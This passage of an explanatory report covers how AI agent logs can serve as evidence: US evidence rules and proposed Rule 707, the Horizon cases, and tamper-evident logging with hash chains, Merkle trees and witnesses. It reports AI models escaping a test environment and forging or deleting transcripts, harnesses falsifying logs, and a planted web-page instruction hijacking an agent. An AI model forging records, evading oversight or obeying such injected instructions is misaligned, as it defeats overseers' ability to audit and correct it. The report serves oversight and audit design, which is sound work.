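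Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated. In the storm-damage case, an engineer who runs the logging software could certify that it stores every tool reply on arrival and that it produced the entry for event 3. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A forensic examiner could certify that the file on the court's drive and the file on the insurer's server have the same hash, and are therefore almost certainly identical. The insurer may need both certificates, because the examiner's does not cover how the original file got onto the server.

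Neither certificate establishes that the roof was inspected in March 2024. The official note to Rule 902(13) gives the example of a certificate showing that a spreadsheet came from a computer; the other side can still argue that the spreadsheet's figures are unreliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the rules, makes the same distinction when it discusses AI, describing the threshold for authenticity as significantly lower than the threshold for reliability. The committee uses "reliability" to mean the soundness of a method and its results, which is close to the archivists' use but puts less emphasis on who made the record.

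The rule against hearsay also separates what was received from whether it is true. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. If the insurer offers the engineer's report to prove the inspection date, the report is hearsay, and the insurer needs an exception such as the one for routine business records. The same report isn't hearsay if the insurer offers it only to show what information the agent had at event 3, because it doesn't matter for that purpose whether the date is correct. An agent log could make the same distinction by labelling a snapshot as proof of what arrived and storing any judgement about its accuracy separately.

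### Handling evidence when a run cannot be repeated

Certificates depend on people who handled the data properly. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard published in 2012, gives guidance on identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. It sets four requirements for the people who do this work:

- Auditability: an independent assessor can evaluate what the handlers did, which requires them to document it.
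- Repeatability: the same procedure with the same instruments, under the same conditions, gives the same result at any later time.
- Reproducibility: the same method gives the same result with different instruments and under different conditions.
- Justifiability: the handlers can show that their actions and methods were the best choice in the circumstances.

The insurer can meet all four when it copies and hashes its log. Anyone with the stored file and any correct SHA-256 program will get the same 64 characters. Rerunning the agent may produce a different result, because the software usually chooses each next word partly at random and a web search may return different pages. Even with the randomness switched off, a supplier's servers may process requests in differently sized groups, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change a word and then everything after it.

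An investigator can remove some of this variation by feeding the agent the stored tool replies instead of running the tools again. If the insurer runs the model on its own computers, the investigator can also keep the random choices, software version and hardware the same. The run may then be repeatable on that machine but not reproducible on another. If a supplier hosts the model, the investigator may control none of these settings, and the supplier may have retired the model.

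Repetition is possible only in a statistical sense. The investigator could run the agent 50 times with the original report and 50 times with the date changed, then count how often the sentence about the roof changes to match. A second laboratory could repeat the test and expect similar counts, although not the same sentences. The counts would show how the agent tends to behave with that report, but not what happened inside the model on the day of the claim.

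Under ISO/IEC 27037, examiners who cannot repeat an acquisition, as when they copy a running computer's memory, should make sure that the process they used was reliable. For an agent run, which also happens only once, this means recording the inputs and tool replies as they arrive. Auditability then depends mostly on the log. Justifiability also requires explanations from people, such as the engineer who decided to store whole pages or the manager who approved the payment. The model's explanation of its own choice can't replace theirs, because it is more text from the process under examination.

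### The unfinished Rule 707

A human expert's testimony in a US federal court has to pass a stricter test than authentication. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. If the expert used an AI system, the judge examines that use too. But the party may instead introduce the system's output through a witness who doesn't know how the system works. The Advisory Committee's example is someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness.

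The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence when a party offers it without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), which followed a meeting that May, recommended publishing a draft. The Standing Committee, which supervises the rule-making, approved the proposal on 10 June, and public comment opened in August, according to the National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025). The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records that it had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments by the following spring.

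Supporters of the proposed rule wanted to close a loophole. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* describes the College's argument that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, so a party shouldn't be able to avoid the safeguards by leaving out the expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

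The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule's wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Some opponents feared that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to do without one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is partly persuasive, since a rule can hardly introduce a practice that is already allowed, but a badly worded rule could still make the practice look respectable.

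Others objected to the rule's scope. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports complaints that "machine-generated" would cover long-accepted evidence, while the rule would do nothing about a forgery if the party offering it denies using AI. Commenters also worried that the rule would cause delay and require technical experts whom poorer litigants can't afford. But without the rule, the party facing an AI system's conclusion may also have to pay an expert to challenge it, and that party may be a criminal defendant with little money.

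One submission in the Advisory Committee's packet for its January 2026 hearing proposed standards written specifically for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt terms meant for human witnesses. On 7 May 2026, the committee went partway towards this with a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence and lists the four requirements in the rule itself. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give notice before trial.

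The note accompanying the redraft is the most useful part for someone designing an agent log. Under the note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. They should also consider whether people independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether the tests resembled the case at hand. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown that the method is reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by proving a low error rate.

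Suppose the insurer's agent had concluded that a storm, rather than years of wear, damaged the roof. The redraft would apply because an engineer would normally give that kind of opinion, and the insurer would need to show how often the agent is right about similar roofs. A complete log of the run would not be enough, because it describes one decision and gives no error rate. Rule 707 would probably not cover the sentence about the inspection date, even though the agent might have got it wrong, because anyone can read a date from a report.

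Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, notes that no rule directly stops an ordinary witness from repeating in court what ChatGPT concluded, according to an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and using the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. The Advisory Committee had thought hearsay a poor fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's approach would at least cover the manager who testifies that "the agent told me the roof was inspected in March 2024". But many hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker with a duty or a motive to be accurate, and it isn't obvious what would replace that duty or motive for a model.

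The committee decided in May not to send the redraft out for comment. It wanted technology experts to examine the redraft at the autumn meeting and help decide whether any rule was necessary. The Standing Committee received the redraft as an information item for its meeting on 3 and 4 June and was not asked to approve it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

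The experts were also to consider a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, meaning convincing fabrications made with AI. Under it, a party that calls an item a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. According to the accompanying note, a witness who vouches for the item will not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may also have been fooled. If the policyholder produced enough evidence that somebody had fabricated the engineer's report, testimony from the insurer's mail clerk could not settle whether the report was authentic, but the firm's own copy might.

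Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October 2026 symposium as an occasion to decide whether the two rules are needed and, if so, how to make them workable. No decision from it appears to be public yet. The symposium could not have put Rule 707 into force, because the committee had already agreed that the redraft would need another round of public comment. Around that time, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about fabricated evidence. It also reported that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, which favours waiting, although that count can't include deepfakes that nobody challenged. Bellin's abstract, posted the same week, already describes Rule 707 as a proposal that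 "did not survive" public comment, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

### What the Horizon cases did to trust in computer records

English courts have gone further than American ones in trusting machines. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the requirement because it believed most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in the data people entered. After the repeal, courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

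The British Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded payment and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases brought by the Post Office and other prosecutors. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 in a civil case and could not afford a lawyer at the trial. In 2007, the High Court found Castleton liable and also ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000.

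Alan Bates and more than 500 other claimants challenged the reliability of the Horizon system in court. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)*, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He called the original version "not remotely robust" and the version that replaced it in 2010 only slightly better. One bug, named after the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, left a screen open after a cash transfer, and each further press of the enter key recorded the transfer again. A subpostmaster who moved £8,000 had four such transfers recorded and an apparent shortfall of £24,000. The subpostmaster had typed the correct figures, and the error was not obvious to the court.

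The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transaction data without a subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the older version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as if the subpostmaster had made it. For several years up to July 2015, the log for staff with the widest access recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did in between, so an auditor could not have used it to detect a changed account. An agent log should therefore record administrators' changes as well as the agent's actions, and a person, a model and a supplier's engineer should never share an account name.

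Horizon also shows how hard the presumption can be to rebut. A subpostmaster could rebut it with evidence that the system was faulty, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held nearly all of that evidence, including a log of known errors. The American rules might not have helped much, because Fujitsu's employees gave statements that the system was working properly, and a similar statement could have supported a certificate under Rule 902(13).

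The presumption has a practical defence. Most computer records that reach a court are probably right, and bringing back section 69 could force prosecutors to prove that every phone and breath-testing machine was working properly. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases, and asked whether any new test should exclude such routine material. The call closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law. A 2024 act of Parliament had already quashed most of the Horizon convictions, but it did not change the presumption.

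*Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), by a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a middle course. The party relying on a system would first disclose its known errors, its record of changes and its security arrangements, and would have to prove more only if these gave grounds for doubt. This would suit agent logs, because it requires little work in ordinary cases and gives the weaker party information it can use to challenge the records. For the storm-damage payment, the policyholder would need the supplier's list of known logging faults and a record of every administrator who accessed the run. The insurer can hand these over only if its contract with the supplier entitles it to them.

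## What tamper-evident logs prove and what they miss

Fujitsu's staff could change Horizon's transaction data, and for years the log of their access recorded too little for an auditor to use. Cryptographers have known since the early 1990s how to keep a tamper-evident log, which reveals such changes but does not prevent them.

### Chaining the eight events

Call the eight entries in the insurer's log e₁ to e₈, and let H stand for a hash function such as SHA-256. If the software stored a separate hash for each entry, someone could delete an entry together with its hash, and the rest would still match. A hash chain closes this gap by feeding each hash into the next:

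hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

The bars mean that the software joins the two pieces end to end before hashing them. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀, such as a row of zeros. So h₁ depends only on e₁, h₂ depends on e₁ and e₂, and h₈ depends on all eight entries and their order.

Suppose an employee of the insurer edits event 5, the web page, to remove a hidden instruction. An overseer who recomputes h₅ from h₄ and the edited entry gets a value that doesn't match the stored h₅. If the employee overwrites h₅ as well, the mismatch moves to event 6, because the software computed the stored h₆ from the old h₅. To hide the edit, the employee has to replace h₅, h₆, h₇ and h₈. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, and the new chain passes the same check as the old one.

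A hash chain therefore protects only against people who can alter some of the log but not all of it. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI agents' genome designs for biosecurity risks, reports that anyone who controls both its log and the program that verifies it can rewrite the log from any point. A shortened log is also hard to spot. The first six entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain, so the insurer could delete the later entries for the approval and the payment and present the rest as the whole run.

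The remedy is to have someone who does not control the log keep a checkpoint, which is a hash that summarises the log at one moment. If the insurer sends h₈ and the number of entries to an outside auditor when the run ends, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one will match what the auditor received. But if the insurer sends a checkpoint only at midnight each day, the employee has until then to edit that day's entries undetected.

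A chain can also remain verifiable after deletions that privacy law may require. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that approves or blocks an agent's tool calls from outside the agent's own machine. The system's chain covers hashes of the contents rather than the contents, so the operator can erase a policyholder's bank details and the chain will still verify.

### Dating documents with other people's documents

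Haber and Stornetta devised such a chain in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) to prove when someone wrote a document. They compared it to a laboratory notebook whose pages are numbered, sewn in and never left blank, so a scientist can't easily insert an entry later. They wanted a time-stamping service that could not issue a false date even if its operator tried.

"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" describes a scheme in which a client sends a time-stamping service only the hash of a document, not the document itself. The service returns a signed certificate with a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the hash, and linking information from the previous certificate. When the next request arrives, the service tells the first client who sent it. The service can't back-date a document, because other clients already hold the certificates that should contain its hash.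 It can't post-date one either, because the certificate would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet. Someone who doubts a certificate can check it against the next client's certificate, then the one after that. The only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up before reaching the end.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining many hashes into one and printing it in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and printed its hashes in *The New York Times*. An insurer whose checkpoint was printed there could not quietly replace every library's copy.

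A time stamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but the document may be much older. Haber and Stornetta noticed that this uncertainty disappears if the stamping is part of the event being recorded. Their example is a telephone switch that can't connect the next call until it has linking information from the last one. The insurer's software could hold back a tool's reply from the model until it had added the reply to the chain.

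An insurance dispute can also last longer than a hash function stays secure. Bayer and colleagues show that the holder can renew a time stamp by stamping the document and its old certificate together under a newer method, provided this happens before anyone breaks the old method. They also correct the 1991 paper's mistake of treating a stamp on the certificate alone as enough.

### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

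To show that event 6 belongs to a chain ending in h₈, the insurer has to supply h₅ and everything after it. That is easy with eight entries, but Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving that a chain of 80 million events contains a particular one might take 800 megabytes. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree.

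The software first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. For the insurer's eight events, L1 to L8 are the hashes of the entries:

```
                   root
              /            \
         N1-4                N5-8
        /    \              /    \
     N1-2    N3-4        N5-6    N7-8
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4      L5  L6  L7  L8
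```

An auditor who holds the root as a checkpoint can confirm that event 6 is in the log with three more hashes, L5, N7-8 and N1-4:

1. Hash event 6 to get L6.
2. Hash L5 and L6 together to get N5-6.
3. Hash N5-6 and N7-8 together to get N5-8.
4. Hash N1-4 and N5-8 together, and compare the result with the root.

If someone has changed even one character of event 6, the last step fails. The policyholder's lawyer could run this inclusion proof without reading the other seven entries. A hash can still reveal a very short entry, since anyone can hash "approved" and "rejected" and see which one matches L7. Software should therefore add a random value to such entries before hashing them.

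The number of hashes grows by one each time the log doubles. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly recording the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Its specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, requires logs to put one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them. Without this, a dishonest operator could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

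### Proving that nobody rewrote the past

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log, and an auditor also wants to know whether a later version extends an earlier one or replaces it. Suppose the auditor received one checkpoint after event 6, before the manager approved anything, and another after event 8. The root for six entries is the hash of N1-4 and N5-6. If the insurer supplies N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8, the auditor can compute both roots.

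If someone edited event 5 between the two checkpoints, the auditor's result won't match the later root if the insurer supplies the original N5-6, and won't match the earlier root if it supplies the new one. The hashes the insurer supplies for this check are called a consistency proof. Laurie and colleagues put its maximum size at one hash more than the number of levels in the tree, or 21 for a million entries. With a plain chain, the auditor would have to go through every entry between the two checkpoints.

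Tamper-evident logs expose tampering only if somebody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log operator can alter an entry without being caught if the operator knows nobody will audit it. Their design needs at least one honest auditor, and whoever submits an entry must pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors at once. An insurer that installs a Merkle tree therefore gains very little if it never sends the root to anyone.

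### Showing different logs to different readers

A dishonest insurer could show the regulator a log in which the manager approves the payment at event 7, and show the manager a log without that approval. The one person who would recognise the approval as false would then never see it. Each log passes every inclusion and consistency proof. Cryptographers call this a split view, or equivocation.

Laurie and colleagues concede that a log could defeat Certificate Transparency's checks in this way, and they leave the remedy out of their specification. The regulator and the manager could expose the fraud by comparing checkpoints, since two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove misconduct, but they would first have to find each other. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent runs, notes that Certificate Transparency asked readers to "gossip" about the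 checkpoints they had seen but did not define how they should do it.

*NovaFabric* instead uses witnesses, an idea from *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015). A witness is a party other than the log's operator. It stores the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only if given a valid consistency proof between the two. Readers reject any checkpoint that lacks enough witnesses' signatures, and they can check the signatures without contacting anyone.

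Suppose there are four witnesses and readers require three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses, so the insurer would need two dishonest witnesses to get both of its logs signed. Syta and colleagues calculate that a group of more than 3,000 could withstand 1,000 conspirators, and their prototype collected signatures from over 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds. An insurer needs far fewer witnesses, but they should have different interests. An auditor and a consumer body would be better than two of the insurer's subsidiaries.

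The readers must also rely on some of the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, a transparency log, pointed out that if two readers trust groups with no witnesses in common, the log can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing. A witness's signature means only that this particular witness has seen no conflict. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* adds that witnesses don't examine what the entries contain.

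### Erasing old keys

Entries made since the last checkpoint can still be altered without detection. If the insurer sends checkpoints at midnight and an intruder takes over the log server at noon, the intruder can rewrite all of that morning's entries. Forward integrity, a property Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described in 1997, protects those entries by changing a secret key after each one.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a simple construction. The log server starts with a key A₁, which it shares with a trusted machine. For each entry, the server uses its current key to compute an authentication code over the chain's latest hash. Only someone with that key can produce the code. The server then computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases the old one. Because the hash can't be reversed, the new key doesn't reveal earlier ones.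 The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can derive every key.

Suppose the web page at event 5 contains an instruction that leads the agent to hand control of the log server to an outsider. If the server has already logged the page and erased A₅, the outsider finds only A₆, which is enough to invent events 6, 7 and 8 but not to rewrite event 5, where the instruction is recorded. The outsider can delete that entry, but the trusted machine will notice when it next receives the log. If the takeover happens before the server erases A₅, the outsider can rewrite event 5 too, which is a good reason to log a web page before the model reads it.

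In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine could forge entries because it holds the same keys as the machine that writes the log. Later schemes avoid this with digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Forward integrity does little for a policyholder who distrusts the insurer. As Crosby and Wallach explain, it assumes that the log's operator is honest until somebody takes over the machine. An insurer that planned to rewrite its log could keep a copy of A₁. Their own design assumes that the operator was never honest, so it depends on outside auditors. The insurer may want both kinds of protection, forward integrity against intruders and outside auditing for customers who distrust the insurer.

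### A valid seal on a false entry

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine, because the attacker can make it write anything and seal it correctly. AI agents have already tried to interfere with the evidence about them. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites an independent investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of forged tool calls.

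In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose a log falsified by the harness, which is the software that runs an agent's loop, calls its tools and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to the harness of a coding agent called aider, then made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This was inevitable, since the harness computed each hash after the content had been altered, but it shows that a verified chain may be weak evidence that a log is accurate.

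A ledger outside the harness exposed all 28. One part of it sat between the harness and the model and copied every request and reply. Another recorded each program that started and each file that changed. The researchers then compared the harness's record with the ledger. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and entries found only in the record had been invented or altered.

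The researchers fixed their rules in advance and then tried the method on 84 further runs with a model from another company. It found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the search for inventions raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set of runs, however, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the rules they had named in advance. That number fell to one only after they had read the records and added exceptions. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the error rates may not carry over to insurance claims.

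Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 records in the later set lacked tool calls that the model had made. Every statement in those records was true, and a hash chain would have verified all 19.

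Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found no outside record in any of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and three kept only a log that the framework itself wrote. A language model did this audit by reading the source code. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Humans checked a sample of the audit, but not this question.

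An outside ledger can miss tampering that happens before data reaches it. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failing test result into a passing one before either the model or the log received it, so the ledger's copy of the conversation also contained the false result. The change was detectable only because the other part of the ledger had recorded the test program's exit code, which shows whether a program succeeded. The ledger has no equivalent check on the engineer's report in the storm-damage claim. If the search tool returned a false version at event 3, only a comparison with the firm's own copy would reveal it.

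Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. The model supplier's records may provide a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's record of all 708 model calls from the later runs, and the copies matched the ledger byte for byte. Such copies would help the insurer in a dispute only if the supplier still had them.

### Which records could support a claim

Organisations rarely claim that a log is intact for its own sake. They claim that a person approves every payment, or that the agent follows a policy. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work out which records could settle such a claim. They call a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

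- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "A manager approves every payment" does not meet this definition. The insurer could rewrite it as "every payment the agent made in March met version 2 of the payment policy, which requires a signed-in manager to approve the account and the amount beforehand". The insurer would also name the approval system's log and the bank's log as the required records.

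An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one payment broke the policy. It is supported if they show that the auditor has seen every payment and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues prove that support is impossible unless the evidence meets three conditions. In their model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own log and may omit actions, but it never records one that didn't happen. Independent writers, such as a bank or a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records.

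All three proofs use the same observation. If two possible histories of March leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, an auditor who sees only the records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of the histories, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

The first condition is coverage, meaning that the evidence must rule out an unrecorded action that broke the policy. If the agent made a payment that broke the policy, the insurer left it out of the agent's log, and no independent record captured it, the records would be the same as if the payment had never been made. The claim that every payment complied would be false, but the insurer's records wouldn't show it. An auditor who reads only those records can therefore never find the claim supported.

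Authorisation must also cover the details that determine an action's effect, which for event 8 are the account and the $8,400. If only the agent's software recorded the manager's approval, the records could be the same even if the manager had approved nothing, or only the sentence about the roof. An independent approval log that leaves out the amount cannot show that the manager approved the $8,400.

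The third condition is that the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity. If the insurer never logged a payment, the signed entries and the checkpoint computed from them are the same as if the payment had never happened, so both still verify. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints therefore can't show that the log is complete, however strong the cryptography is.

A claim is much easier to contradict than to confirm. One payment in the bank's log is enough to contradict an agent's claim that all its payments were approved, if the agent made that payment and a complete approval log contains no matching approval.

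The model assumes that the audited party doesn't invent log entries, but aider's harness did invent entries in Dai and colleagues' test. The proofs of impossibility still hold if inventions are allowed, since that only adds more histories that fit the same records. A contradiction that rests on the agent's log alone would become weaker, because a faulty or hijacked agent might record a payment it never made. The assumption that independent writers are accurate is more worrying. The Post Office made the same assumption about Horizon, whose records turned out to contain errors. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so an insurer could meet them all and still have a payment route that its bank's log doesn't cover.

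### One claim about emails, five sets of evidence

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". Its agent reads and summarises one folder of documents and emails documents to people. The auditable version of this claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The firm's policy requires an authorisation server to hold a grant (a recorded permission) that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

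The auditor starts in state A, with only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but allows the agent to email any address, although the task involves one outside lawyer. That broad permission is a reason for concern, but a configuration doesn't record emails, so the claim is undecidable. Each of the other four states concerns one email and compares records from three writers.

| State and email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Verdict on the email |
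|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, tx-19 | Names a grant | A user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered at 10:02:15, with a matching hash | Met the policy |
| C, tx-23 | Has a confirmation from the chat interface but names no grant | Complete, with no grant that covers the email | Delivered to a press address, with a matching hash | Broke the policy |
| D, tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks the identifier that links records | Lost for that hour when the firm moved its storage | Delivered | Undecidable |
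| E, a fourth email | No entry, although the signature and hash chain verify | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The email in state B complied, but this doesn't support the claim about March, because the auditor still has to match every other delivery to a grant. The email in state C contradicts the claim on its own. The policy requires a grant from the server, but the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. Somebody may well have clicked "confirm", and may have meant to send the document, but the verdict doesn't settle what the person intended or who is legally responsible.

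In State D, the auditor can't find a grant either, but the server's log for that hour is gone, so a valid grant may have existed. The auditor should not call this a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint, so the firm may also have removed the entry and recomputed the chain. A checkpoint could have ruled out a later removal, but not the other explanations. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record which program sent each email and check for a grant before delivering it. The check for a grant would have stopped the email in state C.

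In all five states, the verdict depends on the gateway and the authorisation server, which the agent doesn't control, and not on the firm's hash chain. Zhao and colleagues constructed the records for teaching and have not tested the method on real audits, so nobody knows how often auditors would reach "undecidable". Auditors working with ordinary business records could reach it most of the time.

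### Making a missing entry visible

An insurer can narrow the gap in its own log without a full second record. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of several agents, places observers at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each observer numbers its entries in order. If the tool observer's entries go from 4 to 6, an auditor knows that one is missing. The numbers must come from outside the software under suspicion, because that software could otherwise drop an entry and renumber the rest. Numbering can't reveal an action taken through a route that no observer covers.

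Another method is to decide beforehand which entries a run should contain. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) defines coverage as C = M / N, where N is the number of required events and M is the number of those with a valid record. The insurer might require a request, the policy terms, an approval and a bank record for each payment. If only the approval is missing, C is 3/4. N has to come from a written rule or another system, because if the insurer counted only the entries in the log, missing entries would be left out of both M and N, and C would always be 1. Even when C is 1, it shows only that the required events have valid records. An unexpected second payment would not lower it.

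### Whether a blockchain adds anything

Several designs for agent logs publish their checkpoints on a blockchain. Once the many computers that maintain the blockchain have accepted a hash, the insurer can't withdraw or change it, and anyone can confirm that the matching log existed by then. Brömme's *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes such a design and describes its limits. A compromised logger can suppress what happened and publish the hash of a harmless substitute. The order of hashes on the blockchain may reflect fees and network delays instead of the order of events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which also publishes to a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

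A checkpoint held by an auditor has these limits too, so the choice depends on whom readers have to trust. An auditor might lose the checkpoint, go out of business, or agree to replace it as a favour to a client. A large public blockchain makes such failures much less likely, which is an advantage when the parties can't agree on who should hold the checkpoint or when the record must last for decades. Several independent witnesses provide much the same protection at less cost, as did printing the checkpoint in a newspaper. A private blockchain run by the insurer and its supplier provides less protection than one honest auditor, because the two could agree to rewrite it.

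A public blockchain doesn't automatically prevent split views either. The insurer could publish the roots of two different logs in two transactions and give each reader a reference to only one of them. Readers are safe only if they know in advance which account publishes the log's checkpoints and check everything that account has published.

For a disputed $8,400 payment, a blockchain would add little to a checkpoint held by an auditor whom the policyholder accepts. Neither would reveal a payment that the agent's software never logged, but the bank's record would, and the insurer already receives that record with every statement.

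## How citations are produced and compared with their sources

The bank's record can show that the insurer paid $8,400, but to check that the engineer's report dates an inspection to March 2024, someone has to compare the agent's sentence with the report. How long this takes and how much it proves depend partly on how the system attached the citation.

### Four ways to attach a citation

A system can write its answer first and look for support afterwards. In a common version, a program splits the answer and the available documents into sentences, scores each pair for shared words or similar meaning, and attaches the best match. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena and Gaur, 2025) compared this approach with citing during writing on four datasets. Citing afterwards covered more of the answer with competitive accuracy, while citing during writing favoured precision. An overseer can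 easily check whether a passage attached afterwards supports the sentence. But the program chose the passage after the sentence was written, so the citation is not evidence that the passage influenced the model.

Other systems cite while they write. The agent in *DEEPRUBRIC*, for example, cites its excerpts by their identifiers. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer if the identifier leads to a long document, because the reader has to find the relevant lines.

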